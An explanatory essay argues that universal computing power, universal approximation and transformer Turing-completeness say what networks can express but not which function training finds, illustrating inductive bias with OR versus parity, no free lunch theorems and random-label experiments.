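# Why universal computing power does not decide which function an AI system learns

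## What is a universal computer, and what does it mean to learn a function?

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, given the program's description and enough time and memory. Alan Turing described the first one in 1936, and almost every laptop, phone and server since would qualify if its memory were unlimited. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, have a comparable range. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and with enough of them set the right way, it can approximate almost any function as closely as desired. To set the numbers in a large system, its builders supply examples, and an automatic search looks for numbers that fit them. How the finished system behaves on an input outside the examples depends on which numbers the search found, and neither kind of universality determines which numbers those are.

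### Functions, programs and machines

A function assigns a fixed output to every possible input, whatever mechanism computes it. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, so a function that outputs 0 or 1 for each string is a list of eight outputs. OR outputs 1 when the string contains at least one 1, and parity outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd.

A program is one step-by-step way of computing a function. One program for the parity of three-bit strings stores all eight answers in a table and looks up the one it needs. The essay *Paradigms for computation* points out that a big enough table can compute any function if the input size is fixed. Another program reads the string from left to right, flips a switch at every 1, and reports the switch's final position. It needs no table and works on strings of any length. Both programs give the same answers for three-bit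 strings, so nobody could tell from those answers alone which one was running.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a simple machine that carries out the steps of a computation. It has only a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. This is a Turing machine, and the table is its program.

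OR and parity each need only two states, A and B. Both machines start in A at the left end of the string and move one square to the right after every bit. When they reach the blank square past the end, they print 0 in state A and 1 in state B.

| State | Bit scanned | OR machine | Parity machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | stay in A | stay in A |
| A | 1 | go to B | go to B |
| B | 0 | stay in B | stay in B |
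| B | 1 | stay in B | go to A |

The two programs differ in a single entry, the last.

Different programs can also compute the same function. Turing showed how to write any table of rules as a whole number. A machine that prints 010101 and so on forever becomes a 47-digit number. Turing then added a rule for a situation that never arises, which gives a 58-digit number for a machine that prints the same thing.

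### One machine that runs the others

Once a table of rules is written as a string of symbols, it can go on a tape for another machine to read. In his 1936 paper, Turing used this to design "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". One region of its tape holds the rules of the machine to be imitated, and a second holds a running record of that machine's tape contents, head position, and state. The universal machine reads the latest entry in the record, finds the matching rule, writes the next entry with the change made, and repeats. With different rules in the first region, the same hardware does a different job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes this design, a memory for instructions and data plus a mechanism that carries out the instructions, as a bare-bones model of nearly every modern digital computer.

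The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, and finish in a finite number of steps. Because this notion is informal, the thesis cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and the logician Emil Post called Church's version a "working hypothesis". The evidence for it is still strong. Church's definition of computability looked nothing like Turing's, but the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

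The definition of a Turing machine assumes an endless tape and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some functions are computable in this sense even though computing them may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

With that proviso, all universal machines have equal power, meaning that they can compute the same set of functions. Each can simulate any other by running a description of it as a program. The simulation may be slow, but it gives the same answers. Which function a universal machine computes still depends on the program it is given. For the string 011, the same machine outputs 1 if the OR table is on its tape and 0 if the parity table is there instead.

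### Weights in place of a program

A neural network is built from units rather than a table of rules. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple bent function. A common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The units are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer feeding the next. The bend is essential because without it, any stack of layers reduces to a single linear formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows in two lines of algebra.

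A small network is enough for OR and parity. Let s be the number of 1s in a three-bit string, which is simply the sum of the bits. Three units in the first layer compute s, max(s − 1, 0) and max(s − 2, 0), and the output is

a·s + b·max(s − 1, 0) + c·max(s − 2, 0).

This formula is OR when a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. It is parity when a = 1, b = −2 and c = 2, which can be checked by substituting s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula corresponds to the hardware, and the weights correspond to the program.

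Recent experiments have treated a network's weights almost literally as a program. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without any training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with the computer game Breakout, where the network has 20,486 weights. Two language models then translated one of Astra's networks into ordinary Python code, working from the weights without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

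Such networks are the exception, though, because writing weights works best when somebody already knows a program for the task, and nobody has a short program for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra's written networks got about 50% of the digit test images right, while a network of the same shape that had learned from examples got 97% right.

Learning from examples means searching for weights, usually by gradient descent. The builders choose a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's outputs are far from the labels on the examples. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step, often many thousands of times. Because the search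 is local and depends on the starting weights, it can stop before reaching the lowest possible loss, although *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) adds that it often finds good solutions.

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that works on sequences. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how well each token matches the tokens before it and mixes their numbers into its own in proportion to the scores. A small ordinary network then works on each list separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Each pass through the stack produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass. The number of layers per token is fixed, but the text can keep growing, and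 the model can use it to store intermediate results. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that a transformer run in this kind of loop can simulate any Turing machine. The growing text acts as the tape, and the weights can hold the program.

### Expressible and learnable

A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the network's weights computes it, even if training never finds that setting. The function is learnable by a training procedure if the procedure finds such a setting with a realistic amount of data and computation. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out that training can fail either because no setting of the weights computes the function or because gradient descent cannot reach one that does.

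The second kind of failure can be drastic. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) asked language models to design networks for 20 unpublished puzzle games and to write every weight. The networks from the four strongest models solved between 68% and 90% of the test episodes. Lehmann then reset the weights in the best model's designs to standard starting values and trained the networks for up to six hours a run. The trained networks solved 1% of the episodes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the language models had the games' source code, while the training runs had only sample levels. Even so, good weights for those designs existed, and training did not find them. Lehmann also cites Springer and Kenyon (2021), who found that a minimal network can run the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, without error, but that networks of that size rarely learn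 to do so.

In his notebook entry *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), the statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out eight steps from a network being able to compute a function to the network learning it. The first is that the exact function is among those the network can compute. The last is that gradient descent, with finite data, converges on that function. Theorems about networks approximating any function belong on the second step. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), much of the theory of transformers is also about what they can express, and rather less is about what they can learn.

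### Four examples and two functions

Suppose a learner receives the string 000 with the label 0 and the strings 001, 010 and 100 with the label 1. Sixteen functions on three-bit strings fit these labels, including OR and parity. OR and parity also agree on 111, but OR gives 1 on 011, 101 and 110, while parity gives 0.

As the table above shows, the two programs differ only in their rule for scanning a 1 in state B. The examples cannot separate them because none of the four strings contains more than one 1, so neither machine ever uses that rule. Turing's extra rule was harmless because the situation it covered could never arise, but here the rule that the examples leave unused determines the answer on three other strings.

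The same thing happens in the small network. Suppose we hold the first layer fixed and train only a, b and c by gradient descent, with the average squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. If a starts at 0, the first step takes it to 0.15, the second to about 0.28, and later steps bring it closer to 1. But b and c do not move. On the four training strings s is never more than 1, so the units that b and c multiply output 0, and changing either weight does not change the loss. If b and c started at −1 and 0, the trained network computes OR. If they started at −2 and 2, it computes parity. If both started at 0, it still fits the examples perfectly but outputs 2 on the string 011, which matches neither function. Real training adjusts the first layer too, and its outcome is much harder to work out by hand, but something besides the four labels still has to determine the answer on 011.

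That something is the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the data. In the toy network, the bias comes from the starting values of two weights. In general, it may come from the shape of the network, the search procedure or the way the data are presented. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain why in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Deduction alone cannot establish any relationship between seen and unseen data, so any prediction about unseen data has to rest on an assumption.

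Generalisation means giving the right output on inputs that were not in the training data, and the right output depends on what the builders wanted. If they wanted parity and training produced OR, the network gets every training example right but three of the four remaining strings wrong. A more powerful computer would not help, since any universal machine can compute either function. What decides which function a trained system computes, and how can its builders find out whether it is the one they wanted?

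## What do universality results prove about neural networks?

Mathematicians have proved two kinds of universality for neural networks. The first is universal approximation: a network with enough units can approximate almost any function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The second is Turing completeness: a network that can write and reread its own working can carry out any program. Both results establish what networks can express, but they don't establish what networks can learn.

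### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989) and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved the best-known versions of the theorem. Take any continuous function g, meaning one without sudden jumps, on a bounded range of inputs, and choose any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a network with a single layer of units between input and output whose function f satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range.

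The 1989 proofs used units with an S-shaped activation function. Hutter's *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* gives the more general result that any continuous activation function works unless it is a polynomial. For any given target function and error tolerance, some network with enough units approximates the function to within that tolerance. The network has to be chosen for that function and tolerance, since no single network approximates every function.

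*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) proves a one-dimensional case by building the network by hand. The target is a curve g over the inputs from 0 to 1, with a slope never steeper than M, and the network must match it to within an error of ε. Each unit outputs 0 until the input reaches the unit's threshold, and 1 from there on. The thresholds lie at 0, ε/M, 2ε/M and so on. The first unit's output weight is g(0), and each later unit's weight is the change in g since the previous threshold. At any input, the weights of the units that output 1 add up to the value of g at the last threshold passed, so the network's output is a staircase that meets the curve at the start of every step. Between two neighboring thresholds the curve can move by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the error never exceeds ε. The network needs M/ε units, rounded up.

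For g(x) = x², the slope is at most 2, so this construction uses 20 units for a tolerance of 0.1, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on. At x = 0.52 the last threshold passed is 0.50, so the network outputs 0.25, while the true value is 0.2704. The error is largest just below x = 1, where the network outputs 0.9025 and the true value is close to 1. For a tolerance of 0.01, the construction uses 200 units. Sutherland notes that a builder can use fewer units by adding a step only when the function has changed by ε since the last one. Since x² rises by 1 in total, 10 units are then enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

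Two limits of this example apply to the general theorem. To set the weights, the builder must know g's value at every threshold, but a learner has only some examples. The guarantee also holds only within the range. At x = 3, the 20-unit network still outputs 0.9025, while x² is 9.

### What the approximation costs

With more than one input, the builder needs a grid of cells instead of a row of steps. Suppose that g changes by at most 0.1 within any cell of side 0.05. Then two inputs need 20 × 20 = 400 cells, three need 8,000 and ten need about 10 trillion. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels and would need about 10^1020 cells. Sutherland's construction uses at least one unit per cell. A cleverer construction would not avoid this exponential growth, because arbitrary continuous functions require it.

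In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a lower bound on approximation error, which Hutter explains. Suppose a method describes every function by d adjustable numbers, and small changes in the function always produce small changes in the numbers. For functions of n inputs with slopes of at most 1, the worst-case error is then at least a constant times d^(−1/n). Reducing this error to ε therefore takes roughly (1/ε)^n numbers. Intuitively, describing an arbitrary function to within ε requires recording its average value in each of about (1/ε)^n cells, with a separate number for each cell.

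The condition about small changes excludes constructions that are universal but useless for training. Hutter describes an activation function made by laying all the polynomials with rational coefficients end to end along the number line. A single unit with this activation function can approximate any continuous function of one input between 0 and 1 by shifting to the stretch of the line that matches it. But the stretches for two almost identical functions may be enormously far apart, with bad approximations everywhere in between. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it would probably never get from one stretch to the other.

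The worst functions require exponentially large networks, but others can require much smaller ones. If g has m well-behaved derivatives, the required size falls to about (1/ε)^(n/m). The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* discusses a result by Barron (1993), in which limiting how much the function oscillates removes the number of inputs from the exponent, but the constant that measures the oscillation can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Each of these reductions requires an assumption about the function. Since networks of modest size read digits well, the functions that people want from them must be far from arbitrary, but universality does not show what those functions have in common.

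A network needs far fewer units to fit a set of examples than to approximate a function everywhere. Hutter calculates that 360 switch-like units are enough to give all 70,000 MNIST images any labels, correct or scrambled, provided the images are in general position (a tiny random change to the pixels ensures this). Such a network could fit every example and still mislabel almost every new image.

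Universality is also common. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, and lookup tables can do the same. Sutherland adds that decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions, can do anything in the same sense, though people seldom say so. Some neural network could predict the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and so could some unimaginably large decision tree. Universality therefore cannot explain why neural networks succeeded with language and decision trees did not.

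### Running any program

In theory, a transformer can accept strings of any length, unlike a network with a fixed number of inputs. A class of systems is Turing complete if, for every program, some member of the class can run it. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that the class of transformers is Turing complete.

The main obstacle is memory, because a Turing machine overwrites the squares of its tape, while a transformer can only add to the end of its text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the new tokens record each step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the past moves to find the head's current position, then uses attention to retrieve the symbol most recently written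 there. For instance, if the head starts on the first square and moves right, right and left, it is back on the second square and reads the symbol it wrote there in the second step.

Pérez and colleagues assumed numbers of unlimited precision and "hard" attention, which considers only the best match. Practical transformers use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all the tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to this kind of attention. Precision matters because a network's internal numbers can serve as storage. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites a proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) that packs the machine's entire tape into the digits of those numbers, so the precision has to grow with the memory used.

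All these proofs also need chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers. Without it, the transformer makes a single pass through its layers, however long the input is. Computer scientists compare that pass to circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the functions that fixed-depth circuits can compute with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. AC0 is defined the same way, but without majority gates. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives the following results for an input of n tokens.

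| Intermediate tokens | Precision | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | fixed | only functions in AC0 |
| none, or about log n | about log n bits | only functions in TC0 |
| about n | about log n bits | only functions computable in about n² steps |
| any fixed power of n | about log n bits | exactly the functions computable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute |

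The results for n tokens and for powers of n come from Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), who assumed a form of hard attention. Parity is in TC0 but provably outside AC0, so no fixed-precision transformer can compute it in a single pass on strings of every length.

### One model or a family of models?

A precision of log n bits means about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. That is small, but it grows with the length of the text, while a real model has a fixed precision and a fixed context window, the longest text it can read at once. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs therefore describe a family of ever larger transformers rather than one machine. They apply this objection even to *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), which fixes the precision but lets the window grow with the memory the program needs.

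Cui and colleagues show that, for one fixed model, the system's computational power depends on how it handles text that outgrows the window. A system that replaces old text with a short summary has no more power than a machine with a fixed amount of memory, and it cannot check the addition of arbitrarily long binary numbers. A system that reads from the front of a queue and adds new tokens at the back can do whatever a Turing machine can do in memory proportional to the input. A system with an external memory that it can read and write freely is Turing complete.

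*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing attention mathematically. Softmax attention averages over the whole text, which dilutes the effect of any one token. In a transformer with L layers, changing one of n tokens changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows. But changing one digit in a long sum has to change the answer. A transformer that must prefer each correct token by a fixed margin therefore cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought and unlimited precision. The completeness proofs avoid this result only by relaxing one of its conditions, as Pérez and colleagues did by using hard attention. Qiao and colleagues also prove that transformers of limited precision can carry out any program when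 they run in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools.

As for learning, Pérez and colleagues themselves point out that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

### Expressive power on a fixed budget

Designs that can compute the same functions in principle may not perform equally well on a fixed budget. The best large-scale evidence comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), in which Merrill, Li and colleagues started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it at each token.

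A recurrent layer of the right type can follow a long series of swaps among five objects. If a standard but unproved conjecture about TC0 is true, no transformer can do this in one pass for series of every length. Attention can look up any item in a list too long to fit in a recurrent layer's fixed-size memory. The hybrid can also combine these abilities, for example by tracking which variable holds which position and then looking up that position in a list. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on this combined task, the hybrid stayed close to perfect as the task grew, while pure transformers and pure recurrent networks got worse.

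On ordinary text, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after 49% fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues also trained a series of smaller models and fitted their loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With the exponents held equal, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The projected saving in tokens rises from a factor of about 1.3 at 1 billion weights to 1.9 at 70 billion, although the larger figure lies far outside the range of the fitted models.

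Their explanation is that a model that can express a task needs to learn only a compact mechanism for it, while a model that can't must learn a large table of common cases, which takes more examples. The reduction in training data is better established than this explanation. One variant of the recurrent layer did badly on long series of swaps but improved with data about as fast on ordinary text, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge may conflict with their theory. The theory's main examples come from computer code, but the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the first stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly higher after the next.

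### Must general AI be possible?

Universality also appears in arguments about what AI can ultimately do. The physicist David Deutsch, in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), argues that artificial general intelligence, a program with the full range of human thought, must be possible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical object as closely as desired.
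2. A human brain is a finite physical object, and it thinks.
3. A close enough simulation of a thinking brain also thinks.
4. Therefore some program would make a universal computer think.

Premise 1 goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what a person can work out by following rules. Deutsch defended the premise in a 1985 paper using quantum theory. Some philosophers, most famously John Searle, reject premise 3, arguing that simulating a storm does not make anything wet. But a simulation that gives the same outputs as a brain computes the same function, whether or not it has any experiences. The argument is strong if "thinks" means only computing that function.

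Computational universality establishes that a program that can think exists. It does not give the program's size, its running time or a method of finding it, so it does not follow that a big enough computer will one day think. Deutsch argues that the right program is missing and that more computing power will not supply it. He thinks that finding it will take a breakthrough in philosophy, namely an explanation of how minds create new explanations.

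Universality supports his view that the program is important, but not the claim that a philosophical theory has to come first. Evolution produced human brains without one, and networks learn to read digits without anyone supplying the rules. Whether a search could find a program for general thought depends on how the search works, which the argument does not address.

### Do all minds have the same reach?

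In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and concludes that no machine could be beyond them in kind:

1. A universal explainer can, in principle, understand anything that has an explanation.
2. People are universal explainers.
3. Where people lack speed or memory, they can make up the difference with time and machines.
4. Therefore no AI could understand anything that people could not, in principle, understand too.

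The hardware part of this argument is sound, since a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program. Premise 2 is less well supported. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had an exact definition of a computation, but nobody has a comparable definition of an explanation. Deutsch argues that a limit on what people can explain would be arbitrary, and no better than an appeal to the supernatural. That is a reason to doubt any particular limit, but it doesn't prove that there is none. A person can also carry out a program without understanding it, as when someone follows the rules for long division without knowing why they work.

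Premise 3 does not account for how long the same computation can take on different systems. A computation of 10^15 steps takes about 17 minutes on a machine that does a trillion steps a second, but would take a person doing one step a second about 32 million years. Deutsch accepts that minds may differ in speed and memory, and his conclusion is only about what they could eventually understand. The explanations a mind finds within a year depend heavily on its speed and on which ideas it tries first.

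### Do an architecture's limits cap what AI can do?

The TC0 results invite an argument in the opposite direction, from what a network cannot compute:

1. In a single pass, a transformer can compute only functions in TC0.
2. General intelligence requires functions outside TC0.
3. Today's AI systems are transformers.
4. Therefore today's AI systems cannot be generally intelligent.

Premise 3 is the weakest. A deployed system usually contains a transformer that runs many times, can reread its own text, and often has a memory and tools. The results of Cui and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues show how much these additions change. Premises 1 and 2 also concern inputs of unlimited length. A lookup table would be enough for inputs up to any fixed length, so the limit there becomes a matter of how many weights or intermediate tokens a task requires. People run into a similar limit when they have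 to add long columns of figures at a glance, and they can overcome it by working on paper.

The drawbacks are real, and *Olmo Hybrid* suggests that they affect training on ordinary text. But a theorem about unlimited lengths shows only that a network cannot get every input right, and the argument wrongly infers from this that the network fails on the inputs that matter.

A looped system that can run any program will not necessarily run the right one. Qiao and colleagues tested a loop of the kind they had proved universal. In each round, the language model GLM4.5-air chose the next operation in an arithmetic expression and calculated the result, which simple tools that did no arithmetic wrote back to memory. On 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations, the loop got 83% right, compared with 73% for the same model answering in one go. No theorem ruled out a perfect score, but the model took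 the operations in the wrong order in 60 expressions and miscalculated in another 66.

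## Why does the data not single out one function?

A set of examples determines a function's output only on the inputs in the set. Adding examples reduces the number of functions that fit, but for any input still missing, each possible output is given by the same number of the remaining functions. This follows from counting the functions and requires no assumptions about neural networks.

### Counting the candidates

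In the three-bit example, 16 functions fit the four labels, because each of the four unlabeled strings could have the answer 0 or 1. Eight of the 16 give 1 on 011, as OR does, and eight give 0, as parity does. A fifth example that labels 011 as 0 would rule out OR and seven other functions, but four of the remaining eight would give 1 on 101 and four would give 0. Even after seven examples, two functions remain, and they disagree on the eighth string.

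Whatever a learner predicts for the four missing strings, one of the 16 functions agrees with all four predictions, four agree with three of them, six with two, four with one, and one with none. Averaged over the 16 functions, the learner gets two of the four strings right, the same as if it had guessed by flipping a coin. This is true whether it picks OR, picks parity, or always answers 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues state the general result for functions with n possible inputs and k possible outputs. After m examples, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any input outside the examples, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output.

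Their own example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. Suppose a learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Then 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which makes f(0) = 0. But here is another function that fits:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

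The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic equals x there. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 19, so f(0) = 9. Since 19 is prime, the product is divisible by 19 only at those three inputs, so the two functions differ on the other 16.

### Would a smaller class of functions help?

Statisticians usually advise restricting the learner to a small class of functions, because a large class will contain something that fits by luck. This example has 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Whatever labels the three inputs had, 19 of those polynomials would fit them, so finding one that fits is no evidence that it will fit new data. The class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, has only 361 members. Two examples determine a line, and a third example with a random label would fall on that line only once in 19 times. When a line does pass through all three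 points, the learner has some reason to think it has not merely overfitted, that is, matched the training data much better than it will match new data.

Ebtekar and colleagues then construct another class with 361 members, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which includes the cubic above. Two examples again determine one member, and a third example with a random label would again fit one time in 19, so by this measure the cubic's fit is as impressive as the line's. If the true function is f(x) = x, a learner limited to lines will do well, while one limited to the second class will usually fail to fit even its training data. If the true function is the cubic, the reverse is true.

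It is fair to object to how the second class was chosen. Its leading terms came from the three examples, and a class chosen after looking at the data gives no protection against luck. But somebody could have chosen the same class in advance and the arithmetic would be the same, so the preference for lines has to come from something other than the size of the class.

Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule in general either. Rounding down to the nearest ten is easy to describe, and it gives 0 on the inputs 0 to 9 and 10 on the inputs 10 to 18. But any polynomial that matches it on these inputs has a degree of at least ten, because it must be zero on ten inputs and nonzero on the others.

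### Can experience supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success cannot be the ultimate justification for preferring lines. Simple rules have often solved the thousands of problems people have met, so it seems reasonable to try them on the next one, but learning which bias works is another learning problem.

Their proof reuses the count. If the 256 functions on three-bit strings are numbered from 1 to 256, a learner that knows the right function for each of 100 past problems has a list of 100 numbers, and predicting the next problem means predicting the next number. Each of the 256 functions comes next in equally many of the list's possible continuations, even if all 100 problems so far were parity. To expect parity again, the learner has to assume that later problems resemble earlier ones, and the list does not contain that assumption.

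Natural selection produces creatures that generalise only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive one input x, and only those that output x survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors give the right answers on those three. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first day. In the real original population, some functions were presumably more common than others, because molecules form simple mechanisms more easily than elaborate ones.

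*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the point to methodology in general, arguing that a procedure for deciding whether a way of modelling is adequate is itself a way of modelling, so its own adequacy is also open to doubt. Experience is still useful, but a learner must start with some expectation that problems resemble one another. Even a weak expectation can become enormously stronger over 100 problems.

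### The no free lunch theorems

The problem is older than machine learning. David Hume argued in 1748 that every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that experience cannot support this assumption without circular reasoning. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman added that the assumption is too vague to use. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but every one has also been "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The future could resemble the past in either respect. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) treats the no free lunch theorems as the formal version of both problems.

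Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their error on inputs outside the training data. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many target functions. One of his examples involves cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. The user sets aside some of the examples, trains each algorithm on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on those set aside. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst, yet over all possible targets it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

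The result holds when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but Wolpert noted that some algorithms do have an advantage under other measures, such as squared error. On the missing three-bit strings, for instance, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while guesses of 0 or 1 average 0.5. The lower error comes from choosing a value midway between the two possible outputs, and it gives no information about which output is correct for 011.

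Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to the claim that all algorithms are therefore equivalent. They argue that treating every function as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has given a reason to assume this. They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a user-supplied class of functions. Such an algorithm can be better or worse relative to the class, though the user still has to choose the class. For example, an algorithm that picks the best-fitting line makes sensible use of the class of lines, unlike one that picks the worst-fitting line.

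Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses an even distribution over problems to count how many targets favour each algorithm, not to claim that real problems are distributed evenly. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and showing that those problems are distributed unevenly does not show which algorithm they favour. The two sides partly agree here, since Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any procedure that goes from data alone to a conclusion must have an inductive bias.

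### A network that fits any labels

Many researchers once hoped that a network's limited capacity would supply the bias. If a network could fit only fairly regular patterns, then fitting the training data would be a sign that it had found one. Hutter's calculation that 360 units can give the MNIST digits any labels at all counts against this, but it shows only that suitable weights exist. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary training finds such weights.

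"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" compares standard networks trained on two versions of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One version keeps the original labels, and the other replaces every training label with a random one. The training settings are the same for both. The table gives results without regularisation (extra measures against overfitting).

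| Network | Weights | Training labels | Correct on training images | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (designed for images) | 1.65 million | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

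Chance accuracy is 10%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit labels on images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

So the capacity of the Inception network cannot explain why it does well on real photographs, because it has the same capacity when it learns nonsense. Regularisation does not explain much either, since adding two common forms raised the test score on real labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The Inception network and the plain network are about the same size, and both give every training image its real label. But the Inception network gets 86% of new images right and the plain network 52%, so they have learned different functions.

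Zhang and colleagues presented their result as a puzzle for the theory of generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that a model as simple as a polynomial behaves in the same way. Take a polynomial of degree 150, and train it to minimise its error on the data plus the penalty

γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1,

where w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on are the coefficients. The penalty makes high powers of x expensive without forbidding them. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial stays close to a straight line. If the data are noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise perfectly. Wilson also reports the same pattern on CIFAR10 photographs with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method: it fits every label even when some are wrong, and its accuracy on new images falls gradually as the share of wrong labels rises.

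Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule out any function. It explains the random-label experiment without any limit on capacity. However, a neural network has no such penalty written into it, and where its preferences come from is a separate question.

### Real problems are not drawn evenly

The main reply to no free lunch is that nobody needs a learner for all possible functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards the same structure. The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program, since at most one string of bits in about 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than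 the string itself.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables of data. On most of the datasets, the compressed file was far smaller than a plain list of the labels, even with the network's size included. Compression on that scale would have been almost impossible if every possible set of labels had been equally likely.

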